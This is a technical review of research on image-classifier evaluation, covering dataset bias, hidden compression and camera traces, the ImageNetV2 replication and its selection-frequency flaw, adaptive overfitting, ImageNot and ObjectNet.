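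Saleknia and Sabokrou also point to how poorly people do at this task. Liu and He asked 20 machine learning researchers to classify 100 images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. The participants could look through labelled training images for as long as they liked, and they averaged 45.4 per cent. Saleknia and Sabokrou find it odd that a network with 7,000 weights should reach 72.4 per cent if the task requires understanding content. Their point about the network is fair, because one that small has little capacity to represent thousands of kinds of object. The low human score is weaker evidence, because a person cannot keep count of what appears in a million pictures, and even a classifier that used only the average colour did better than the participants. The text classifier also scored 66.1 per cent using descriptions of things that anyone can see in the images.

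### Grouping images without dataset labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure of how much datasets differ in content. They use DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images to produce similar features for differently cropped, resized and recoloured versions of the same image. DINOv2 should therefore respond less to resizing than most networks do.

Saleknia and Sabokrou computed DINOv2 features for each image, reduced them to 20 numbers and used k-means to sort the images into three groups by similarity, without using dataset labels. They then matched the groups to the three datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95 per cent, compared with 33.3 for chance. With five datasets, accuracy was 31.5 per cent, compared with 20 for chance. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8 per cent accuracy. A larger version of DINOv2 raised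 this to 96.4 per cent but did not improve accuracy on the datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the earlier results suggested.

However, a linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features, this time with dataset labels, scored 66.9 per cent. The features must therefore contain much more information about the dataset than the grouping revealed.

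Saleknia and Sabokrou answer that some of this information is still about resolution. They used another program to enlarge DataComp images and sharpen their detail, then tested whether a linear classifier could tell the originals from the enlarged copies using DINOv2 features. It was right 76.6 per cent of the time, although the content was the same. Grouping the images without labels was 50.0 per cent accurate, the same as chance. This is good evidence that a classifier will use traces of resolution in DINOv2 features when doing so improves its accuracy in training, and that the grouping is much less sensitive to them.

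But the grouping can also miss real differences between datasets, because the algorithm sorts images by the largest distinctions in their features, perhaps people versus products, and two datasets may differ mainly in smaller ones. A trained classifier can combine hundreds of slight differences in how often various subjects appear. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried two to ten groups and found about the same weak match with the datasets each time, but ten groups are very few to cover all the subjects on the web.

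DINOv2 may also be insensitive to some of the differences. It was trained to give similar features to a close-up and a wide view, or to a dark picture and a bright one, which tends to remove information about framing and lighting. Photographers differ in how they frame and light their pictures, and YFCC's images are darker than those in the other two datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that DINOv2 also may not represent specialised subjects or fine distinctions that were rare in its training images.

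Both sides are partly right. The artificial textures show that networks use traces of image size, and the written descriptions show that content alone is enough for about two-thirds accuracy. No experiment has measured how much each contributes to the 84.7 per cent accuracy, and it may be impossible to separate them cleanly because small images and product pictures may often be the same images. The evidence does not show that most of the accuracy comes from resizing.

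### Why naming the dataset is a different task

None of these results show that an object classifier uses the same cues. Training rewards a dataset classifier for using anything that separates one collection from another, but it doesn't reward an object classifier for this. If every image in an object classifier's training set had the same compression, it might help another program identify the dataset, but it wouldn't help tell cats from dogs.

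A trace helps a classifier recognise objects only if it is more common in some classes than in others. If most of the cat pictures were heavily compressed, for example, the compression would work like the watermark, except that nobody could see it. To find out whether object classifiers depend on such traces, researchers have to examine networks trained to recognise objects, and preferably control how the traces are distributed during training.

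### Traces of cameras and compression in trained networks

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) used 47 trained networks as encoders, extracting features from each image without changing the networks' weights. Some networks had learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, some had learned from images without labels, as DINOv2 did, and others, CLIP and similar models, had learned from images and captions.

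Ramos and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs with various settings for compression, sharpening and resizing, often too slightly for a person to notice. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from an image encoder's output. There were six possible levels of compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing. With the best of the CLIP-like models, the classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time for each property. Models trained without labels generally retained the least information about these settings.

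Ramos and colleagues did the same for cameras, using photographs from Flickr whose files record the camera and its settings. People may photograph different things with different cameras, so the researchers covered the middle 95 per cent of every picture, leaving only a border. With any of the CLIP-like models, a classifier could then pick the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time, and with some models more than 30 per cent. Guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test images, so the classifier could not have relied on individual people's habits.

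An encoder might retain information about the camera without this affecting how it represents objects, so Ramos and colleagues tested recognition directly. They labelled each test photograph according to the ten ImageNet training photographs with the most similar features. In one version, they gave the training photographs of the correct class the same compression as the test photograph and all the others a different one. In another, they did the reverse. The objects were the same in both versions, so an encoder that ignored compression would have scored the same. The scores differed considerably for the CLIP-like models and some of the networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects of the same kind.

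These arrangements are extreme, and Ramos and colleagues had to build a separate training set for each test photograph. When they assigned compression settings at random, which is closer to ordinary conditions, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting.

To test the effect of cameras, the researchers took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner among many others. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the first one, and an encoder with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85 per cent. The wrong photographs resembled the first one only in the type of camera, but this sometimes outweighed a nearly identical scene.

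This is evidence that the encoders' measure of similarity depends partly on the camera, but it does not show why. Ramos and colleagues suspected that the dependence was related to how much the software altered images during training, because the least sensitive models had trained on heavily altered images. They could not settle the question using models that were already trained, because the training data were often private.

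### Tying compression to the class

A year later, many of the same researchers proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that networks become sensitive to these traces because the traces help predict the label during training. They tested this by controlling the relation between compression and class in ImageNet.

They defined 22 compression settings by combining eleven quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of zero, compression was unrelated to class, and at 100 per cent, every image in a class had the same setting. Even then, about 45 classes shared each setting, so compression could only narrow the candidates from 1,000 to about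 45.

Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version. On the original ImageNet test images, weak links between compression and class caused no noticeable loss of accuracy compared with no link, but accuracy fell further as the link became stronger. On test sets they made with the same link as the training set, accuracy rose as the link became stronger.

This is the pattern a shortcut should produce. The networks had the same architecture, and their training images showed the same objects with the same labels. Recompression itself cannot explain the loss of accuracy, because Stojnić and colleagues also recompressed the images for the network whose training set had no link between compression and class. The training sets differed only in that link, so the networks must have relied on compression to recognise the classes. On an ordinary held-out test with the link intact, the network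 that relied most on compression would have scored best.

Stojnić and colleagues found the same trend with two vision transformers, and again when they tied the class to the amount of resizing instead of JPEG compression. Networks trained on images whose compression was linked to their class also retained more information about resizing, the camera's manufacturer and its aperture, though none of these had been part of that experiment. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to faint, pixel-level traces in general.

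Measurements inside the networks suggest how this happens. The early layers contained plenty of information about compression, both in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet and in the one trained with a strong link between compression and label. In the later layers, which prepare the final answer, the ordinary network lost some of this information, while the other gained more. Ordinary training thus appears to teach a network to discard information about compression unless it helps predict the label.

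The artificial links were far stronger than the natural one in the 1,000-class ImageNet. Cramér's V measures how closely compression and class are linked, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the class fully determines the compression setting. ImageNet scores 0.047. In the experiment, a probability of 10 per cent gave a score of about 0.1, and links that weak did no visible harm. Compression is therefore unlikely to explain much of an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet.

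The full ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, has a slightly stronger natural link of 0.067. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on it were consistently more sensitive to the traces, which agrees with their explanation. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on generated images of the ImageNet classes, all saved at the same high quality. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its training photographs. It is also possible that some sensitivity develops even when such traces have no link to the class.

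### Camera settings and captions

The natural link to an image's subject may be stronger for camera settings, because photographers choose them to suit the subject. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million LAION images that still had their camera metadata and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because photographers can't get close to the players.

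They drew three training sets from these images, each with 6.4 million. The first was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and a combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. For the second, they chose images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised the figure to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's method.

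The network trained on the strongly linked set was consistently the most easily misled, both on the pairs of photographs from smartphones and older cameras and on the tests with altered compression and resizing. The network trained on the weakly linked set tended to be the least easily misled. Recognition of ImageNet classes was also best with the weakly linked set and worst with the strongly linked set. A vision transformer and a ConvNeXt gave similar results. However, there was no clear trend in how much information the features retained about each setting.

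This experiment is closer to real training than the compression experiment, but it isolates the cause less well. Each training set contained different photographs, whereas the compression experiment used the same ones throughout. Choosing only the common topics for each camera setting may also have changed the variety of the photographs. Stojnić and colleagues report that the topic proportions were generally consistent across the three sets, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

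### Blur, greyscale and colour changes

If networks learn these traces because they help predict the label, then randomly damaging the traces during training should make them less useful. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet, where the links between traces and labels are natural and weak. Blurring some of the training images made the network noticeably less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and greyscale conversion reduced its sensitivity to all three.

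They measured sensitivity as the gap in accuracy between the arrangement of traces that helps the network and the one that misleads it. With the three alterations, the gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points for compression, from 4.2 to 1.8 for resizing and from 3.5 to 1.6 for the type of camera. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.2 to 77.3 per cent. The original gaps show that a network trained in the usual way does depend on these traces, but its accuracy is only a few points lower when they mislead it than when they help it.

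The gaps can also be reduced after a network has been trained. Stojnić and colleagues added a single linear layer to the end of a finished network and trained that layer so that another program could no longer identify an image's compression from the layer's output. The gap for compression fell to 0.8 points. The gaps for resizing and camera type fell to 2.3 points each, although the layer had been trained only to hide compression.

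The network trained with the three alterations also did better on some unusual test images. Its accuracy rose from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on a set of sketches. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to the weaker dependence on camera and compression traces. That may be part of the reason, but training on greyscale photographs also gives a network practice in recognising objects without colour, which would help with sketches in any case.

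## Repeating the ImageNet test with new images

By 2018, researchers had spent nearly ten years choosing between image classifiers by their scores on the same test images, so the best scores might have held only for those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet following the original procedures, then ran published classifiers on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Torralba and Efros had compared datasets that different people had built for different purposes, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to change only the individual images.

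### Rebuilding the two test sets

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy there, so Recht and colleagues could look up its keyword. The most common keyword in the "airplane" class was "stealth bomber", so a new set made up of airliners would have been a different test. They gave their new set the same proportions as CIFAR-10 of the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10.

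One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the original images and picked about 9,000 candidates, following the original written instructions. A second took the role of the project's leaders and rejected unclear pictures. They also removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

For ImageNet, they made a new version of the validation set, which most researchers use as the test set. They collected pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of a class with a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

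The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both the new and the original images. They then drew ten new images per class with the same spread of frequencies as the originals. If 40 per cent of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, four of the ten new ones came from that range. These 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2.

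### Three gaps

If a classifier does worse on the new images, the loss can have three causes. Let $S$ be the old test set and $\mathcal{D}$ the population of images it came from, and let $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the new test set and its population. Write $L$ for the classifier's error rate on each. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test results as follows:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

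The adaptivity gap is how much the old test set understates the classifier's error because researchers used that set to choose the classifier. The distribution gap is the change in error from the old population of images to the new one. The generalisation gap is the random sampling error in the new test set. Nobody had used the new images to choose a model, so ordinary sampling theory applies to this gap. With 10,000 images, it is at most about 1 percentage point in either direction at 95 per cent confidence, and about 2 points at 99.99 per cent.

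The other two terms both contain $L_{\mathcal{D}}$, the error rate on the old population. Nobody can measure this rate, so the two terms can't be separated for a single classifier.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model of 2018 lost the equivalent of about five years of progress on the more lenient measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

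The order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old. For ImageNet, in per cent, the line is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, had an accuracy of 78.3% on the old test set. The line gives $1.11 \times 78.3 - 20.2 = 66.7$% for the new one, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The table shows the same calculation for other models, including Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became standard.

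| Model | Old accuracy (%) | Predicted (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The line is accurate for modern networks but 1.5 points too low for AlexNet and more than 5 points too low for Fisher vectors. The changes in rank among the top models mean little, because PNASNet and NASNet have the same accuracy on the new images to one decimal place. The slope is steeper for CIFAR-10, at 1.69. Later researchers measure a model's effective robustness by how far it lies above such a line.

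### The argument from the slope

Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning had produced much of their advantage, the advantage should shrink on new images. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy on the old ImageNet images rose by 26.4 points. If a third of that gain had come from adaptation to those images, accuracy on the new ones should have risen by about 18 points, but it rose by 28.2. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, the best network was 12.8 points ahead of a simple method based on random features, and its lead grew to 22.4 points on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drops, and they mainly suspected the distribution gap.

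They acknowledged that this does not rule out every form of adaptive overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the order and the slope would not have changed.

A slope above 1 is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a harder test can produce one without any change in how robust the models are. Recht and colleagues themselves offer a simple model of this, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with skill $s$ gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Averaging over all the images gives its accuracy $\alpha$:

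$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The second expression puts accuracy on the probit scale, where 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier drops by the same amount on this scale. But in percentage points, a classifier near 98 per cent loses much less than one near 85, so a line through the plotted accuracies will have a slope above 1.

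The published figures fit this well. For the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper's summary table, the drop ranges from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points, but on the probit scale it is always between 0.42 and 0.47. For the eight ImageNet classifiers, it is between 0.31 and 0.36 on that scale. The better models were therefore no more robust in this sense, but their drop was hardly larger either, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting. Among the ImageNet classifiers, PNASNet had the largest drop and AlexNet the smallest. The difference between them amounts to about one and a half percentage points, which is not much more than sampling error but could reflect a little adaptive overfitting in the newest models.

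### Easier and harder pictures

The slope does not explain why the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues retuned the classifiers, trained them on some of the new images and ran several other checks, but none of these accounted for the size of the drop. In their earlier CIFAR-10 study, retuning recovered only about 0.6 points.

Choosing different pictures from the same Flickr candidates had a much larger effect. On the ten images of each class that workers selected most often, which had an average selection frequency of 0.93, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. On images that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, with an average frequency of 0.85, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On ImageNetV2, with an average frequency of 0.73, it was 11.8 points lower. The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

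Selection frequency therefore strongly affects accuracy, which makes the drop on ImageNetV2 harder to understand. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly lower than ImageNetV2's. The new images should therefore have been a little easier, judging by the workers' votes.

### Noise in the workers' votes

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in how the new images were matched to the originals. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a picture, and the same estimate corresponds to a different true share in a carefully filtered collection than in a raw one.

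Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear ones that 90 per cent of people would select and unclear ones that 60 per cent would. Of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 800 are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them, while only 200 of 1,000 Flickr candidates are clear. Ten workers judge each picture, and a researcher matches the ImageNet and Flickr pictures that exactly eight workers selected. A clear picture gets eight votes about 19 per cent of the time and an unclear one about 12 per cent.

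| Pictures with eight votes out of ten | Clear | Unclear | Share of all people who would select them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 86 |
| From Flickr | 39 | 97 | 69 |

The two groups have identical votes, but most of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones that by chance received more votes than they normally would. A new test set built from them will be harder than the old one, even though each worker's vote was honest and unbiased.

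Engstrom and colleagues worked out how strong the effect is under simple assumptions. Let $p_1(s)$ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and $p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$ the distribution among the candidates, and suppose these are beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ and $(\alpha, \beta)$. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

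$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, about 71 per cent of the matched set is what the researcher wanted and 29 per cent is unfiltered Flickr images. Using forty workers would reduce the unfiltered share to 9 per cent, but no finite number of workers would eliminate it.

Researchers cannot detect the problem by re-examining the votes they used for matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. Only new flips can distinguish these coins from two-headed ones. So they collected new votes from 40 workers for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for ImageNet and 80.7 per cent for ImageNetV2, which reversed the order that Recht and colleagues had found.

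The new workers had passed a quality check, so the two rounds of voting differed slightly. But the effect also appears in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes is responsible.

They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so they corrected for the noise in two ways. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, gave a drop of 4.6 points. Their preferred estimate, from a fitted model of the true frequencies, was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, which leaves about 30 per cent of the original drop unexplained. Some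 of that remainder may also be noise, because the model doesn't account for some workers being stricter than others.

Recht and colleagues had taken the drop in accuracy as a sign that classifiers are brittle even when someone carefully repeats the original method of collecting images. If Engstrom and colleagues are right, however, most of the drop arose because the new images were less clear examples of their classes than intended. Classifiers still do worse on unclear images, but people also select those images less often as examples of their class.

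The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so it is no longer clearly above 1. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this removes one piece of evidence against adaptive overfitting. It is not evidence for such overfitting, because each point gained on the old images still comes with a gain of about one point on the new ones.

Part of the drop may instead come from pictures that contain several kinds of object, since ImageNet accepts only one label for each picture. Anzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cite an earlier estimate that 30.0 per cent of ImageNet's images and 34.4 per cent of ImageNetV2's have more than one valid label. That difference could explain 4 points at most, if accuracy on each kind of image were the same in both datasets. *The Impact of the Single-Label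 Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) makes its own count and attributes a substantial part of the drop to such images. This explanation may overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, since workers may also hesitate over cluttered pictures, so adding the two shares could count part of the drop twice.

### Competitions with a hidden second test set

Researchers who copy a test set by hand always leave some doubt about how much the copy's distribution differs from the original's. Competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, remove most of this doubt because the organisers split the test data at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see only their public score until the competition ends, and then the private score decides the winner. Because the split is random, any systematic difference between the two scores suggests that entrants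 adapted their models to the public part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions and looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within 2 points and about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Of the five with larger differences, one had a split that was not properly random, and the others had very little test data, such as 90 examples or recordings from only seven people.

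Adaptation to the public test set should be worst among the leaders, so the meta-analysis also examined the top tenth of entries in the four largest contests. One contest, to classify product photographs, had 5,859 entries, and the public and private scores of its top entries still agreed closely. In another, public scores overstated private ones by about 1 point. A stricter statistical test found more differences than chance would produce, particularly among the leaders, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, such a test detects even trivial differences. Based on these results, the meta-analysis suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

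Kaggle contests run for less time than researchers have used ImageNet, and entrants never have the test labels, whereas anyone can download the labels of ImageNet's validation set. This makes the contests a cleaner but milder test of adaptive overfitting.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Statistical theory explains part of this result. Choosing the best of $k$ models by their score on $n$ test images inflates the winner's score by at most about $\sqrt{\ln k/(2n)}$ on average, if nobody used the test images to design the models. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so even the best of a million such models would have its score inflated by only about 1.2 points. The inflation can be greater when each new model depends on earlier scores, because researchers might then have reached an enormous number of different models. Recht and colleagues suggest that the real number is much smaller,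 since almost everyone trains similar networks on the same images by similar methods.

Their other suggestion is that researchers respond only to clear improvements on the previous best score, so little information about the test images leaks into the next design. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) found that this protection can fail in controlled attacks on four multi-task language-model benchmarks. The attacker learned little more than which submissions had set a record, but could still produce winners whose lead did not hold up on held-out data. These were deliberate attacks on benchmarks with several scores, so they don't show that ordinary work on ImageNet had the same effect.

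ImageNet's 1,000 classes may help too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work from 2019 showing that test sets with many classes are harder to exploit.

### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues tested only models trained on the original data. Researchers might also have fitted the architectures to ImageNet, by keeping the designs that worked best on its particular classes and photographs. If so, those designs would lose their advantage on a very different dataset, even when trained on it from scratch.

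Salaudeen and Hardt built such a collection in *ImageNot* (2024). Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with about 1,000 images each, but the two share no classes. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web pictures, and a program chose them by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two collections apart was right 97.0 per cent of the time.

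They trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. They fixed the budget for tuning each model in advance to avoid steering the results towards the order they already knew. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 on ImageNet, but the nine models ranked in the same order. The best network was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine models, the relative gains on one dataset plotted against those on the other lie on a line with a slope of 1.01.

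This is strong evidence that a decade of competition on ImageNet produced designs that are better at learning from photographs in general. But the evidence is limited to nine designs, each chosen because it was a landmark, and some of the gaps between them are large. Ranking two similar models would be a harder test for a benchmark. The experiment also does not show what any of the networks had learned. A better design might be better at finding objects, or at finding whatever cues predict the label in each collection.

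### How far rankings transfer in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons suggest that model rankings on ImageNet carry over well to similar photographs but much less well to other kinds of image. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models trained on unlabeled images. Their accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 with their accuracy on drawings and other renditions, on sketches, and on photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

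*BioBench* (2025) compared 46 trained models on ImageNet and on nine tasks with scientific images. ImageNet accuracy explained about a third of the variation in the scientific scores, and the rank correlation was 0.55. Among models above 75 per cent on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.42. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually weaken when the models compared have similar scores. But a biologist choosing a model today is choosing among these high-scoring models, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which of them will do best on scientific images.

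This does not contradict Salaudeen and Hardt, who trained each design from scratch on the new collection. *BioBench* starts from models already trained, often on different data, so its rankings reflect the training data as well as the design.

Adaptive overfitting also remains an open question. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice and examines whether benchmark rankings are still valid when researchers do it. Differences between published models can be small enough to come from luck or adaptation to the test set.

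### Quirks that the new images share with the old

ResNet-152 labels 67 per cent of ImageNetV2 correctly, whereas guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1 per cent. It cannot have done this by memorising its training images, so textbook overfitting is not a serious explanation for high ImageNet scores. The evidence against adaptive overfitting is nearly as strong. The hand-built copies, the Kaggle contests and ImageNot each have a different weakness, but all suggest that adaptive overfitting is small, perhaps a percentage point or two where it occurs at all.

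These results don't rule out that the classifiers learned patterns peculiar to the collection. Recht and colleagues took their new pictures from the same website and period as the originals, and chose them in the same way, because they wanted the two distributions to match. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them would therefore score as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

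There is some evidence that ImageNet has regularities of this kind and that networks use them. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) studied a version of ImageNet built from web pictures chosen by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. They trace the difference to ImageNet's annotators looking at each picture before accepting it, which favours simple, stereotyped views of an object. ImageNetV2's workers did the same, so its pictures share this bias.

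Labels can have quirks too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored classifiers against a new and more careful set of labels for the validation images. Among the weaker half of the models, those that did better on the old labels also tended to do better on the new ones, but this relationship weakened among the best models. One would expect this if the best models had begun to reproduce the habits of ImageNet's labellers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) concludes that networks seem to owe part of their accuracy to features specific to ImageNet that people do not notice. To measure how large that part is, experimenters have to break the link between those features and the object, for example by photographing familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

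## New backgrounds, viewpoints and lighting

A network that recognises frying pans partly by the kitchen around them should do worse when the pan is on a bed. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tested for this dependence with household objects. They randomly chose each object's room and orientation and the camera's position, so none of these could help a classifier guess the label.

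### Household objects in assigned positions

ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Nearly 6,000 workers on Mechanical Turk took the pictures at home with their phones. For each picture, a program assigned the worker one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object. The phone played an animation of a box turning to the assigned rotation, then kept the box on the screen while the worker lined the object up with it. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

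The instructions described almost every object in words only, because workers who had seen a picture of a chair might have looked for one like it. The researchers also told the people checking the pictures to reject only clear violations, so that the collection would not favour pictures that are easy for humans. Even so, they discarded about 48 per cent of the 95,824 pictures. Many of the discarded pictures were photographs of a screen showing the object, taken by workers who didn't have the object itself.

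The collection still has some regularities. People hold certain objects more often than others, some kinds of object usually come in particular colours, and everything is small enough to move around a house. The pictures are also easy in some ways, since the object is usually near the centre with little or nothing in front of it.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on ObjectNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures of the same 113 classes. ResNet-152 labelled only 29 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, although it had lost just 11 points on ImageNetV2. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing. CLIP and other models trained on much larger collections have since scored far higher on ObjectNet.

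Seven people who said which objects were present in the ObjectNet scenes were right about 95 per cent of the time. Their task was slightly different from a classifier's, because a person can name several things in a cluttered room, while a classifier's single answer has to match the one labelled object.

### Rooms, angles and rotations

To estimate how much each of the three controls contributed to the drop, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms for each class from ResNet-152's best to its worst, then averaged the ranked results over all the classes. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms. The same procedure gave differences of about 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. They argue that a classifier that ignored these conditions would have scored about the same in all of them. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned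 to its ImageNet level.

But ranking the results in this way produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. There are about 164 pictures per class, or 41 per room. Suppose a network is right 29 per cent of the time in every room. Its score on 41 pictures will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points. The highest of four such scores is on average about two standard deviations above the lowest, so luck alone would produce a gap of nearly 15 points. The figure is slightly lower if some classes are much harder than others, but the reported effect of the room is still about what chance would give. With three camera angles, chance would give about 10 points, so the angle probably does have some effect. To measure these effects fairly, one would have to choose the best room for each class using half of the pictures and calculate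 the accuracy on the other half.

The second check was fine-tuning. ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it, but its makers made an exception to retrain the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Accuracy on the rest rose from 29 to 39 per cent with 8 training pictures per class, and to 45 per cent with 16. With 64 per class, which used about half of the pictures, it reached only 50 per cent.

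Barbu and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes from the controls, since a network would have quickly learned any superficial peculiarity of the pictures. The result also makes it unlikely that the earlier layers described the objects well and only the last layer relied on misleading cues, because retraining the last layer should then have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Either the earlier layers did not extract the necessary information, or many of the pictures are just hard.

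### Cropping the picture to the object

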